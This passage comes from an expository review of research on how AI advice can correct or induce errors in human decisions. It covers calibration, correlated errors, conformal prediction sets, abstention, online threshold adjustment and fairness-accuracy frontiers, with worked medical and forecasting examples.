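Among the scans that the doctor put at 20%, those with a higher AI probability were less likely to show the disease. None of the five disputed scans, which the AI put at 95%, showed it, compared with a quarter of the 20 that the AI put at 25%. A doctor who sensibly gave more weight to higher AI confidence would be misled. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, proved that such reversals can prevent any user who reasons this way from making the best decisions, even if the AI is perfectly calibrated. They propose calibrating the AI separately at each level of the person's own confidence. In the example, the AI would then give the five disputed scans a probability of 0%, and the doctor would keep all 115 right answers.

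The person's confidence gives the AI extra information, so using it can reduce AI-induced errors without sacrificing corrections, or enable more corrections without inducing more errors. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, tested this in a card game with 703 participants. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed the colour of a card drawn from the pile, and could revise the guess after seeing the AI's confidence. For one group, the researchers skewed the visible cards so that the AI's confidence, though calibrated, fitted poorly with the players' own. Another group saw equally skewed cards, but the researchers had recalibrated its AI with data from 302 other players.

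Recalibration raised both the share of wrong first guesses that players corrected and the share of right first guesses that they kept by about 2 percentage points. A guess counted as right if it named the more common colour in the pile. The statistical evidence was weak for the increase in corrections and very strong for the increase in right guesses kept. Both effects were small, but there was no sign of a trade-off between them.

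A person and an AI can also exchange forecasts until they agree. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) requires each party's forecasts to be calibrated given the other's latest forecast. Then, whenever one party responds with a substantially different forecast, the new forecast is closer to the truth on average. Squared error cannot fall forever, so the parties must eventually agree, and their final forecasts are more accurate than either party's first ones. A similar guarantee holds for the quality of decisions when the parties exchange only recommended actions.

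An AI can meet the condition in practice, because an algorithm can adjust its forecasts to do so. It is much less clear that people would meet it. Agreement could also be slow. Forecasts are guaranteed to come within 10 percentage points of each other in 90% of cases only within 1,000 rounds, though real conversations might need far fewer.

### When the AI shares the person's errors

People often have to use an AI before anyone has data on how good it is at their task. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) asked when a person can still be sure of benefiting from the AI. In their main model, the person knows how accurate their own forecasts are and how those relate to the AI's forecasts, but knows only a minimum for how closely the AI's forecasts follow the truth. The goal is a rule for combining the two forecasts that lowers squared error however good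 the AI turns out to be.

Such a rule exists whenever the AI's forecasts have some positive relationship with the truth and its errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated with the person's. If the errors are positively correlated, the rule exists only if

shared error < minimum signal × (1 − R²).

Here shared error is the largest plausible covariance between the person's errors and the AI's, and minimum signal is the smallest plausible covariance between the AI's forecasts and the truth. R² is the share of the variation in the truth that the person's forecasts explain. If they explain 30%, shared error can be up to 70% of the minimum signal. For an expert whose forecasts explain 90%, the limit is 10%. So an AI that repeats people's mistakes can be safe for a novice but unsafe for an expert.

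Byun and Wilder also give a rule for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to run an experiment. The rule lets the AI overrule the person only if doing so would be worthwhile even under the least favourable assumption about the AI's quality. The AI therefore need not be certain of the answer, as long as overruling is clearly worthwhile.

They then measured how human and AI errors were related in practice. People and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini had predicted the effect sizes in 43 social science survey experiments, and the correlation between their errors was 0.22. On ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, the correlation between experts' errors and those of GPT-5 was 0.96.

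The ForecastBench figure calls for caution because errors on yes-or-no questions tend to be correlated even between forecasters who share no information. Every forecast that misses is too low if the event happens and too high if it doesn't. The experts also had a mean squared error of 0.514, whereas always answering 50% would give 0.25. Telling GPT-5 to forecast the opposite of what typical forecasters would say cut its error from 0.451 to 0.216. Results like these could arise if some outcomes had been coded the wrong way round.

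Byun and Wilder tried several prompts meant to make the AI's errors differ from people's. Of the 12 combinations of prompt and dataset, only the same contrarian instruction, applied to the survey experiments, made the correlation between their errors negative. It made GPT-5-mini less accurate alone, raising its squared error from 0.0285 to 0.0351, but it improved the forecast that combined the model's predictions with people's. That forecast had an error of 0.0049, compared with 0.0051 under the ordinary prompt and 0.0052 for the best forecast based on people's predictions alone. The gain is slight, and Byun and Wilder conclude that developers would need to train models specifically to complement people.

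### When people count the same evidence twice

An AI can also make people worse when they misjudge how much of its advice is new to them. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, show that for squared error and some similar measures,

benefit of AI help = value of the AI's new information − cost of using it badly.

A perfect Bayesian who knows exactly how the AI's information relates to their own is never worse off, on average, for seeing it. Amin and colleagues compare this ideal with correlation neglect, the tendency to treat two sources as independent when they rest partly on the same evidence. A doctor who has read a blood test and then hears an AI's opinion based on the same test may count the test twice.

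In their model, the person and the AI each average a number of clues about an unknown quantity. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. Write τ₀ for the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, τ_H for that of the person's clues and τ_A for that of the AI's, where precision is the inverse of variance. If T is the sum of the three, someone who ignores the overlap has an expected squared error of

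1/T + 2λτ_A/T².

The first term is what the error would be if the clues really were independent, and the second is the error added by their overlap. When λ is below one half, even a weak AI helps. When λ is above one half, the AI makes the person less accurate unless its precision exceeds (τ₀ + τ_H)(2λ − 1).

The table shows which arrangement has the lowest error at three levels of overlap. Both τ₀ and τ_H are set to 1, so an AI with a precision of 1 is as precise as the person.

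| Overlap | Person alone is best | Person with AI is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | never | below 1.55 | above 1.55 |
| 67% | below 0.68 | 0.68 to 1.10 | above 1.10 |
| 85% | below 1 | never | above 1 |

Amin and colleagues call these regimes impairment, complementarity and automation. At 67% overlap, advice from an AI half as precise as the person raises the expected error from 0.500 to 0.507. A perfect Bayesian would use the same advice to lower the error to 0.483, so the loss comes from how the person uses it. Withholding the AI would avoid the loss but forgo the possible gain. Teaching people to discount shared evidence, or designing the display to separate what is new, could avoid the loss and achieve the gain. These are average errors, so the model does not give separate harm and correction rates.

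Making an AI more capable does not necessarily reduce the share of its knowledge that people already have. If each new version draws more clues at random from the same pool, that share stays about the same. It changes when the AI gains access to a different kind of evidence, such as a new sensor. Amin and colleagues also recommend training AI systems to predict what people miss instead of what they already know. To do that, developers need records of what people concluded without the AI, matched to what turned out to be true.

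## Can both errors be limited by offering several answers or leaving cases undecided?

In the earlier example of an AI with d = 1.5, no threshold let the AI correct 75% of a person's errors while keeping the harm rate to 5%. It could meet such targets if it were allowed to give a list of possible answers or leave some cases undecided. Its advice would then be less definite, and someone would still have to settle the open cases.

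### Lists that usually contain the right answer

A prediction set is a list of possible answers meant to contain the true one with a stated frequency, called its coverage. The standard way to build one is conformal prediction. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) describes the simplest version. The designer takes past cases not used to train the AI and scores each by how poorly the true answer fitted the AI's prediction, such as 1 minus the probability the AI gave that answer. With 99 past cases and a coverage target of 90%, the cutoff is the 90th-lowest score. The list for a new case includes every answer that scores at or below the cutoff.

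If the new case comes from the same source as the old ones, its true answer's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it falls in the first 90 with probability 90%. This guarantee holds however accurate the AI is, but a poor AI needs long lists to reach 90% coverage.

However, coverage is an average. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that lists may contain the correct answer much more often for some kinds of case than for others, and that a list of every possible answer meets any coverage target. A list also doesn't show which answer is most credible, so people have to find their own way of choosing.

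*Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels* (Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman, 2016) works out the shortest lists that reach a given coverage. Each answer takes up one place on a list and adds its own probability to the coverage, so the shortest lists include every answer above a probability threshold. This is the Neyman-Pearson lemma again, with list length in place of harm. If no answer reaches the threshold, the list is empty, but a designer can fix this by adding the most probable answer.

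Sadinle and colleagues also show that good overall coverage can hide poor coverage of a rare class. It can similarly hide poor coverage of the questions a person gets wrong. If someone is right 90% of the time, lists with 90% coverage might include all of their right answers and none of the ones they missed, or they might omit 10% of the right answers and recover 90% of the missed ones. Controlling both errors requires a separate target for each.

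### Pruning and extending a person's list

Noorani and colleagues set such targets in *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification*. The person first lists the answers they find plausible, and the AI then removes some and adds others. The loss rate is how often the AI removes the right answer when the person had listed it. The recovery rate is how often the AI adds the right answer when the person had left it out. These are the harm rate and the correction rate, applied to lists instead of final decisions.

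The user chooses a maximum loss rate, ε, and a minimum recovery rate, 1 − δ. The AI then looks for the shortest lists that respect both. If H is the person's list, C the final list and Y the right answer, the problem is to

minimise the average length of C, subject to P(Y ∉ C | Y ∈ H) ≤ ε and P(Y ∈ C | Y ∉ H) ≥ 1 − δ.

Putting an answer y on the final list for case x always takes up one place, but the benefit depends on whether the person listed y. If they did, keeping it reduces losses and doesn't affect recoveries. If they left it out, adding it increases recoveries and doesn't affect losses. Both effects are proportional to the answer's probability, p(y | x). The problem therefore splits into two separate packing problems, one for answers the person listed and one for answers they left out, each with its own best threshold.

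The proof reaches the same result by attaching a price to each limit, λ₁ for losses and λ₂ for missed recoveries. It first allows answers to be partly on a list, which makes the problem linear, and then shows that the best solution never needs partial answers. An answer belongs on the final list if

p(y | x) ≥ 1/λ₁ when the person listed it, or p(y | x) ≥ 1/λ₂ when the person did not.

The AI uses independent thresholds for pruning and adding, so a stricter limit on losses does not reduce recoveries.

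These lists are the shortest possible only if the AI knows the true probabilities and the person's list depends only on evidence the AI also has. A doctor who has examined the patient has evidence the AI lacks, so the best rule would use probabilities that take the doctor's list into account, as in the recalibration that Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose.

### A worked example

Real AI systems can only estimate probabilities, so Noorani and colleagues set each threshold from past cases using the conformal method. Suppose a hospital wants a loss rate of at most 10% and a recovery rate of at least 75%, and has records for 26 patients. In 19 cases, the doctor's list contained the right diagnosis, and the three lowest probabilities the AI gave that diagnosis were 2%, 6% and 11%. In the other 7, the doctor's list omitted the right diagnosis, and the AI gave it probabilities of 3%, 15%,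 22%, 30%, 41%, 58% and 70%.

The designer ranks the 19 probabilities from highest to lowest and takes the 18th (0.90 × 20 = 18), which is 6%. For the 7 missed diagnoses, the designer takes the 6th (0.75 × 8 = 6), which is 15%. The doctor then lists pneumonia and bronchitis for a new patient.

| Diagnosis | On the doctor's list | AI's probability | Threshold | On the final list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
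| Pneumonia | yes | 50% | 6% | yes |
| Pulmonary embolism | no | 28% | 15% | yes |
| Asthma | no | 10% | 15% | no |
| Heart failure | no | 8% | 15% | no |
| Bronchitis | yes | 4% | 6% | no |

The AI replaces bronchitis with pulmonary embolism, so the list still has two items. The AI leaves out asthma, at 10%, but would have kept it if the doctor had listed it.

If the hospital raises the recovery target to 85%, the threshold for adding falls to the lowest of the seven values, 3%. Asthma and heart failure join the list, which now has four items. The pruning threshold stays at 6%, so the AI still removes bronchitis, at 4%, even though it would have added bronchitis if the doctor had left it out. With a target of 90%, seven cases are too few to support any threshold, and the AI has to add every diagnosis the doctor left out.

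The conformal method gives a weaker guarantee than Tong and colleagues' method. For a 5% limit, it needs only 19 cases that the person had right, compared with 59 for theirs, but it guarantees only that the loss rate averages 5% or less over all the samples a designer might have drawn. With 19 cases, there is a 38% chance that the designer's sample produces a threshold with a true loss rate above 5%.

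### What happens to the trade-off

A system can always meet both limits because it can add answers to its list. For example, in a task with two possible answers, the AI with d = 1.5 can meet a loss limit of 5% and a recovery target of 75%. It removes the person's answer when its signal exceeds 1.645 and adds the other answer when the signal exceeds 0.83. Between those values, the list contains both answers, which happens in 17% of cases for a person who is right 90% of the time.

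When the person is wrong, the list contains only the right answer 44% of the time, both answers 31% of the time, and only the wrong answer 25% of the time. Someone who keeps their own answer whenever the list includes it will correct 44% of their errors, with a harm rate of 5%. An AI with the final say achieved the same result when its harm rate was capped at 5%. The list improves on that only if the person can choose well between the two answers when it contains both.

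If the designer always requires a single answer, the two thresholds must be equal, and reducing harm again means fewer corrections. Limiting the average length of the lists has a similar effect, because places used to keep the person's answers can't be used for new ones.

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, say the main drawback of prediction sets is that real decisions often require a single option. They had people make the final choice, and in three tasks people were more accurate with conformal sets than with sets of a fixed size. A plausible reason is that the size of a conformal set shows how uncertain the AI is.

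### Results for images and diagnoses

Noorani and colleagues tested their method on ImageNet-16H, a set of 1,200 photographs distorted by noise, which people had sorted into 16 categories. The list representing one person's answers for each photograph actually held the one or two labels that several people had chosen most often. They also used DDXPlus, a set of synthetic patient records. In place of a doctor's list, they used one drawn from the diagnoses that accompany each record, which a rule-based system had generated.

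Each cell in the table gives coverage and average list length. Noorani and colleagues set the target coverage for the AI alone to match what the combined method reached, so that the two would differ mainly in list length.

| Task | Person's list | Person with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very noisy images, one label | 72%, 1.00 | 88%, 1.36 | 88%, 1.48 |
| Very noisy images, two labels | 80%, 2.00 | 90%, 1.49 | 91%, 1.65 |
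| Less noisy images, one label | 93%, 1.00 | 98%, 1.43 | 98%, 2.27 |
| Less noisy images, two labels | 96%, 2.00 | 98%, 1.77 | 98%, 2.10 |
| Diagnosis with GPT-5, one label | 71%, 1.00 | 91%, 1.59 | 91%, 1.76 |
| Diagnosis with GPT-5, two labels | 87%, 1.95 | 93%, 1.65 | 93%, 1.95 |
| Diagnosis with GPT-4o, one label | 71%, 1.00 | 90%, 2.84 | 88%, 4.64 |
| Diagnosis with GPT-4o, two labels | 87%, 1.95 | 93%, 3.14 | 90%, 9.12 |

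(An appendix to the paper labels the GPT-5 results GPT-5-mini.)

When the person's list had two labels, the combined lists were often shorter and more likely to contain the correct label. The second label often added nothing, and the AI could remove it at little risk. When the person gave only one label, coverage rose only because the lists grew. The 88% coverage for very noisy images therefore can't be compared with the 72% of images the crowd labelled correctly, because someone would still have to choose from any list with more than one label.

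The paper's tables label one column "δ", which the paper defines as the largest acceptable share of missed recoveries, but the reported coverages make sense only if the column gives the recovery target, 1 − δ. For very noisy images with one label, the column shows 0.70 and the loss limit is 5%. If 0.70 is the recovery target, coverage would be 0.7245 × 0.95 + 0.2755 × 0.70 = 88.1%, close to the reported 88.2%. Coverage would be only 77% if 0.70 were δ, because the recovery target would then be 30%.

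With GPT-4o, raising the recovery target lengthened the lists more than tightening the loss limit did. When the person gave one diagnosis and the recovery target was 65%, tightening the loss limit from 2% to 1% lengthened the average list from 2.51 to 2.56. Raising the recovery target from 50% to 65%, with the loss limit at 1%, lengthened it from 1.77 to 2.56. Keeping the person's answer takes up at most one place on the list, but finding an answer the person missed may mean adding several candidates. A better AI needs fewer candidates, which is why the lists with GPT-5 were so much shorter.

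The quality of the person's list matters too. A third test involved predicting violent crime rates in US communities, with ranges instead of lists as answers. Noorani and colleagues simulated two human experts by adding noise to the true rates. With the less accurate expert, whose ranges contained the truth 76% of the time, the combined ranges were about 4% narrower than the AI's own at the same coverage of 86%. With the better expert, they were 13% narrower at a coverage of 95%.

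### Leaving cases undecided

Sadinle and colleagues note that declining to classify a case amounts to listing every possible answer. When only two answers are possible, listing both is the same as leaving the case undecided. With 50 possible diagnoses, a list of three is far more informative than no decision, so abstention is mainly useful for yes-or-no questions or when a specialist can take over.

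Leaving some cases undecided can bring the error rate below that of the best rule that decides every case. *Ask for More Than Bayes Optimal* (Ndaoud, Radchenko and Rava, 2024) studies how many cases must be left undecided to reach a given accuracy. Suppose two equally common classes produce normally distributed signals with variance 1 and means 3 apart. The best rule that decides every case is wrong 6.7% of the time. Leaving the most ambiguous 10% of cases undecided halves the error rate among decided cases, but reducing it to 1% requires leaving 28% undecided. Ndaoud and colleagues stress that a rule can reach almost any accuracy by deciding very few cases, which shifts the work to experts. The aim is therefore to meet the error limits with as few undecided cases as possible.

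Rava and Gang pursue that aim by limiting each of the two errors separately. Their ideal rule uses two thresholds for the likelihood ratio between the classes. It assigns one class above the upper threshold and the other below the lower one, and leaves cases in between undecided. If some rule can meet both limits while deciding every case, the two thresholds coincide and no case is left undecided.

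Rava and Gang count errors only among decided cases. Suppose that, of 1,000 defendants who will not reoffend, a tool classifies 200, wrongly labelling 40 of them as future offenders, and leaves the rest undecided. By Rava and Gang's measure, the error rate is 20%. The measure in *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints* (Kalan, Deng and Hamidi, 2026) divides by all 1,000 and gives 4%. This second measure is closer to the harm rate, but a tool can do well on it by rarely deciding, which Rava and Gang chose their measure to prevent. Kalan, Deng and Hamidi address the problem by minimising the number of undecided cases, and they say that controlling both errors requires leaving some cases undecided.

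That drawback can be serious. Rava and Gang tested the method on the COMPAS records of 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida, using age, number of previous offences and COMPAS score. The table gives averages over their 1,000 random splits.

| Limit on both errors | Average share left undecided |
|---|---|
| 30% | 35.5% |
| 25% | 64.0% |
| 20% | 95.8% |

At the 20% error limit, the method classified nobody in 570 of the 1,000 splits. Even 20% is a high error rate for decisions about people's liberty, so with this evidence, abstaining mostly means not using the tool.

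Limited data is one reason cases are left undecided. In a simulation with normal signals 2 apart and a 10% limit on each error, a rule based on the true distributions left 19.4% of cases undecided. Rava and Gang's method, which used 500 past cases from each class to set thresholds, left 42.2% undecided. It leaves more cases undecided to guarantee that both limits hold with at least 95% probability. A method from Ndaoud and colleagues, which sets thresholds so that the errors observed in past cases meet the limits, left fewer cases undecided. But it exceeded at least one limit in 49.5% to 77.3% of simulated datasets, depending on how far apart the classes were.

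### Who settles the undecided cases?

In these papers, an undecided case does not count as an error. But if the AI abstains and a person who has already answered keeps a wrong answer, that is a missed correction. Abstention can therefore satisfy the limits on both errors, as the papers count them, without correcting the person's mistakes.

Referral to someone else can do better. In the two-answer example above, the AI leaves 17% of cases open. Suppose a specialist takes them and is right 90% of the time, whether or not the first person was. The correction rate rises from 44% to 72%, while the harm rate rises only from 5% to 6.5%. No threshold could achieve this with the AI's evidence alone. The gain comes from the specialist's judgment, and abstention helps by directing that judgment to the cases where the AI's evidence is weakest. Berger and colleagues' procedure, in which a second person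 settles disagreements, makes use of extra judgment in a similar way. (An AI's silence may also influence the first person, a complication that these calculations ignore.)

### Adjusting thresholds as people change

Thresholds based on past cases can fail when people change how they work. A doctor who learns that the AI is good at spotting rare diseases may stop listing them, which changes which answers the AI has to recover. Noorani and colleagues call this "Human-to-AI Adaptation" and propose an online version of their method that adjusts the thresholds after every case.

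The method works with cutoffs for the score, 1 minus the AI's probability, so a higher cutoff lets more answers onto the list. When the person listed the right answer, the AI updates the cutoff b for pruning:

- if the AI removed the right answer, b rises by η(1 − ε);
- if the AI kept it, b falls by ηε.

η is a step size. With ε = 5% and η = 0.1, each right answer lost raises the cutoff by 0.095, and each one kept lowers it by 0.005. One loss therefore offsets 19 kept answers, so the cutoff settles only where losses make up 5% of these cases. When the person left out the right answer, the AI updates the cutoff for adding answers in the same way.

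The cutoffs can't drift far outside the range from 0 to 1, because above 1 the AI includes everything and below 0 it includes nothing. The observed loss rate after N relevant cases therefore differs from ε by at most (1 + η × max(ε, 1 − ε))/(ηN). With the numbers above, the loss rate is within one percentage point of ε after 1,095 cases. With larger steps, the cutoffs adjust faster to change, but the lists vary more in length.

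The proof makes no assumption about how people behave or where the cases come from. In one test, people's lists grew from two labels to three partway through. In another, the images used to set the initial thresholds came from different categories than the later ones. The online method stayed close to its targets in both tests, while the method with fixed thresholds drifted away from them.

But the guarantee applies only to the long-run average. It would hold even if the AI's probabilities were random numbers, because the method would make up for periods of short, bad lists with periods of long ones. The guarantee doesn't protect a patient who arrives during a bad period.

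### Limits for a whole conversation

In *Multi-Round Human–AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements*, Noorani and colleagues extend the online method to conversations. In each round, the person gives a list of answers and a message, and the AI replies with its own list and message. The person decides when to stop, and the system learns the right answer only after that.

The user writes one rule for when the AI must preserve an answer and another for when it must supply a missing one. In the paper's experiments, the AI causes a loss if its list omits the right answer in any round where the person's list includes it. It misses a recovery if neither list includes the right answer in the last round. The thresholds stay fixed during a conversation. Afterwards, the AI updates the threshold τ for losses to

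max{0, τ + η(E − ε)},

where E is 1 if a loss occurred at any point in the conversation and 0 if not. A second threshold follows the same formula for missed recoveries. After T conversations, the share with a loss is at most ε + (1 + η)/(ηT). With a step size of 0.1, the excess over the target is at most 11 percentage points after 100 conversations and 1.1 after 1,000. The slack matters at the start, because both thresholds begin at zero and the AI's first lists omit every answer it is not certain of.

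These limits are shares of all conversations, unlike the loss and recovery rates in the single-round method. If a person has the right answer in half of all conversations, a 5% limit allows the AI to drop it in 10% of those conversations. The difference is even greater for missed recoveries, where a 50% limit never requires the AI to add anything for a person whose final list omits the right answer in fewer than half of all conversations.

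The method also depends on learning the right answer after each conversation. That is easy in an experiment, but a diagnosis may take months to confirm, and some patients never have the test that would confirm it. If hospitals learn the truth mainly for patients who get worse, the thresholds will suit those patients but may not suit others.

### Do better lists lead to better decisions?

Noorani and colleagues first tested the conversational method with two language models. GPT-4o-mini played a doctor who knew the patient's age, sex and first symptoms, and DeepSeek-Chat played an AI with other clinical evidence. The simulated doctor abandoned more correct diagnoses when the limits on losses were looser, and found more of those it had missed when the limits on missed recoveries were stricter. However, its instructions included "DO NOT stubbornly repeat your previous answer" and described the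 AI's suggestions as informed by evidence the doctor lacked, so the simulation is weak evidence of how readily a real doctor would follow the AI.

They then ran a study in which 50 people completed a total of 1,000 interactions. In each interaction, a participant saw a cluttered image for one second and estimated how many shapes of a given kind it contained, as a range of three consecutive numbers. An AI that had analysed a noisy copy of the image then showed its own list of possible counts. The participant looked again for half a second and revised the range, the AI updated its list, and the participant gave a final range. Participants could not improve their results just by giving wider ranges, because every range had to contain exactly three numbers.

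Participants worked with one of three versions of the algorithm, which differed in their limits.

| Version | Limit on losses | Limit on missed recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 50% |
| B | 30% | 50% |
| C | 5% | 70% |

Among participants using version A whose first range contained the right count, 35.3% later excluded it when the AI's list omitted it, compared with 5.1% when the list did not omit it. Among participants using version B whose first range missed the right count, 35.8% later included it when the AI's list included it, compared with 6.4% when the list did not.

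These differences are large, but the images the AI got wrong were not a random selection. An image with many overlapping shapes is hard for both the AI and the person, so people might lose more right answers on the images where the AI also fails, whatever its list contains. Only the comparisons between versions rest on random assignment, which the researchers carried out by rotating through the three versions. Those comparisons point the same way, as participants abandoned more right answers with version B than with A and recovered more missed ones with A than with C. With only about 17 people per version, though, a few unusual participants could have influenced the results. Noorani and colleagues do not report the average length of the AI's lists in this study, so it is unknown how much the stricter limits lengthened them.

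Noorani and colleagues' rule against harm allows the AI's lists to lose a set share of the answers a person had right, and it does not cover the decisions people make after seeing the lists. This guarantee is weaker than the one described in their summary for lay readers, which says the AI should never push a person to abandon a correct judgment. If people reacted as the study's participants did, lists that lose 5% of the answers a person had right and recover 70% of those the person missed would lead to final decisions with a harm rate of roughly 6.6% and a correction rate of roughly 27%.

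## What do results on fairness constraints show about the trade-off?

Research on algorithmic fairness deals with a problem of the same form. A single rule, such as one for approving loans, produces an error rate for each of two groups of people, and changing the rule to help one group may hurt the other. Harm and missed corrections are also two error rates produced by one rule, so results on fairness can help locate the frontier between them. They also raise the question of whether an AI's harms and corrections fall equally on different groups, which the calculations so far have left out.

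### The fairness-accuracy frontier

Liang, Lu and Mu (2023), in *Algorithm Design*, study algorithms that make a yes-or-no decision about each person, such as whether to treat a patient, using inputs like scans and lab tests. Each possible rule gives a pair of error rates, one for a Red group and one for a Blue group, and the pairs achievable with the available inputs form the feasible set. One pair dominates another if it is no worse on Red's error, Blue's error or the gap between them, and better on at least one. The fairness-accuracy frontier consists of the feasible pairs that no other feasible pair dominates.

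People with different values will choose different points on this frontier. A utilitarian minimises the total number of errors, a Rawlsian (after the philosopher John Rawls) minimises the error of the worse-off group, and an egalitarian minimises the gap in error between groups.

The shape of the frontier depends on which group has the lower error under each group's best rule. Inputs are group-balanced if each group has the lower error under its own best rule. The frontier is then the ordinary Pareto frontier, along which one group's error can fall only if the other's rises. Inputs are group-skewed if the same group has the lower error under both rules, perhaps because its medical records are more accurate. The frontier then also includes rules that raise both groups' errors but narrow the gap between them.

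In one example from Liang and colleagues, half of each group needs treatment, and a test gives the right answer for 75% of Red patients and 67% of Blue patients. Following the test is the best rule for both groups, with error rates of 25% and 33%. The only way to equalise the error rates is to ignore the test, which raises both to 50%.

If the inputs reveal which group each person belongs to, the algorithm can treat the groups separately. Any achievable error for Red can then be combined with any achievable error for Blue, so the feasible set is a rectangle. The frontier starts at the corner where both groups have their lowest possible errors. It runs along the side where the worse-off group stays at its lowest error and the better-off group's error rises towards that level. The only remaining choice is whether to make the better-off group worse off for the sake of equality.

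### Harm and missed corrections as the errors of two groups

Liang and colleagues do not apply their results to AI advice, but the results do apply if the two groups consist of cases instead of people. One group contains the cases a person has right, the other contains the cases they have wrong, and the algorithm decides whether to switch the person's answer. With two possible answers, the first group's error rate is the harm rate, and the second group's error rate is the rate of missed corrections, or 1 minus the correction rate.

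Unless some of the AI's evidence is conclusive, the best rule for the first group is never to switch, which gives no harm and 100% missed corrections. The best rule for the second group is always to switch, which gives 100% harm and no missed corrections. Under its own best rule, each group has a lower error than the other group, so the inputs are group-balanced and the frontier is the ordinary Pareto frontier, which is the ROC curve from the two-answer setting flipped vertically.

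Better evidence widens the feasible set towards the corner where the harm rate and the missed-correction rate are both zero. An AI with useless evidence can only switch answers at random, so the two rates add up to 100% and the feasible set is a straight line. If the AI could tell the two groups apart, the set would be a full square that included the zero corner, and the trade-off would vanish. In fairness research, an algorithm often has access to the group label, but here the label is whether the person is right, which is what the AI is trying to find out.

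The analogy fails for choosing a point on the frontier. Many people who design and regulate algorithms value equality between groups of people, but nobody wants the rates of harm and missed corrections to be equal for its own sake. For the AI with d = 1.5, the two rates are equal at 23%. Both the egalitarian and the Rawlsian would choose that point, which would cut the accuracy of a person who is right 90% of the time to 77%. The most accurate threshold would raise that person's accuracy to 91.2%.

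The analogy can give even stranger results when there are more than two possible answers. Suppose an AI detects every error but finds the right replacement only 70% of the time. It can keep the harm rate at zero while missing 30% of corrections. Under Liang and colleagues' definition, the frontier would also include rules that deliberately spoil right answers, up to a harm rate of 30%, because they narrow the gap between the two rates.

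### Group-specific thresholds

In *Fairness vs Performance*, Wilms and Heitz (2026) study what form the best decision rules take when a decision maker, such as a bank or hospital, must balance its own goal against fairness between groups. In their model, each decision has one value for the decision maker and another for the person it affects, and both can depend on the outcome. They measure fairness with a single score calculated from each group's average benefit.

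They prove that when rules can treat groups differently, every rule on the frontier sets a separate threshold for each group on the probability of the relevant outcome, such as repaying a loan or having a disease. The proof resembles that of the Neyman-Pearson lemma. If a rule does not use a threshold, the decision maker can gain by shifting some decisions from one probability level to another while keeping the group's average benefit the same.

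The best threshold sometimes favours the people with the lowest probabilities. Wilms and Heitz describe a treatment that saves sick patients but has severe side effects for healthy ones. If a treated patient is sick, the patient and the decision maker each gain 1. If the patient is healthy, the patient loses 1 and the decision maker loses 0.5. Without a fairness requirement, the decision maker treats everyone whose probability of being sick is at least 33%.

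In their simulated population, the decision rule first narrows the gap between groups by treating more of the better-off group, including people who are probably healthy, which lowers that group's average benefit. Once the rule treats everyone in that group, it can narrow the gap further by withholding treatment from the people most likely to be sick. When it withholds treatment from someone who is certainly sick, the decision maker loses 1 and the group's benefit falls by 1. For someone who is 60% likely to be sick, the decision maker loses 0.4 and the group's benefit falls by only 0.2, so the decision maker loses twice as much for each unit of equality.

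Wilms and Heitz cite proofs that when a regulator requires equal harm rates or equal correction rates for two groups of people, the best rules use ordinary thresholds, so an AI would overrule people where the evidence of error is strongest. But a regulator might instead require the AI's interventions to be right equally often in both groups. According to another proof they cite, the best rule might then use a reversed threshold, so the AI would not correct the clearest errors in one group but would overrule people in more doubtful cases.

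Wilms and Heitz also show that the frontier depends only on the population, the values attached to each decision and the fairness score, not on whether designers adjust the training data, the training process or the finished model's outputs. They compared explicit thresholds with an existing training method on census data, to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. The training method had no access to the protected attribute, yet it learned an approximate version of group-specific thresholds. It was less accurate than explicit thresholds even at its most accurate setting, where the best threshold is the same for both groups and knowing a person's group gives no advantage.

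For harm and correction, this means that a better training method can bring an AI up to the frontier for its evidence, but only better evidence can move it beyond that frontier. Wilms and Heitz's theorem allows only one fairness score, so it does not apply to a requirement that two groups have both equal harm rates and equal correction rates.

Measuring how far a real system is from its frontier requires data. In *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, Liu and Molinari (2024) show how to estimate Liang and colleagues' frontier from a sample and test whether a less discriminatory alternative to an existing algorithm exists. A hospital could similarly ask whether another rule could correct as many errors as its AI does while causing less harm.

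Testing is harder when the decision determines whether anyone learns the outcome. A bank, for example, sees repayments only from people it lends to. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) extend the tests to such data in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*. For certain measures of accuracy and fairness, if the data show that an existing yes-or-no algorithm is off the frontier, they can construct an alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. Missing outcomes can also hide AI-induced errors. If an AI overrules a doctor who wanted a biopsy, nobody may ever do the biopsy that would have shown the doctor was right.

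### Adding a harm cap when the AI can defer

In Charusaie and Samadi's extension of the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the system can answer a case or defer to a person. For a case with evidence x, let fⱼ(x) be the probability that the system gives answer j, and let f_D(x) be the probability that it defers. The system's accuracy is the average over all cases of

Σⱼ fⱼ(x) × P(j is right | x) + f_D(x) × P(person is right | x).

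This formula is linear in the probabilities that the designer chooses. If the limits are linear too, finding the best rule is a linear programme, which computers solve routinely. Randomness makes the best rule easier to find because it lets the system defer only some of the cases of a given type. Under a limit on the expert's time, the system can rank the types by how much accuracy each gains per unit of that time, defer them in that order, and split only the last type if there isn't time for all of its cases. If it had to defer all cases of a type or none, finding the best rule could mean comparing an enormous number of combinations.

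Charusaie and Samadi list seven kinds of limit that fit this form, including limits on the expert's workload, on errors for a particular answer and on several kinds of unfairness. They do not list a harm cap, and their informal description seems to exclude one. Under that description, the person's decision must not affect the limit when the system answers a case itself. Harm depends on that decision, because an answer is harmful only if the person would have been right.

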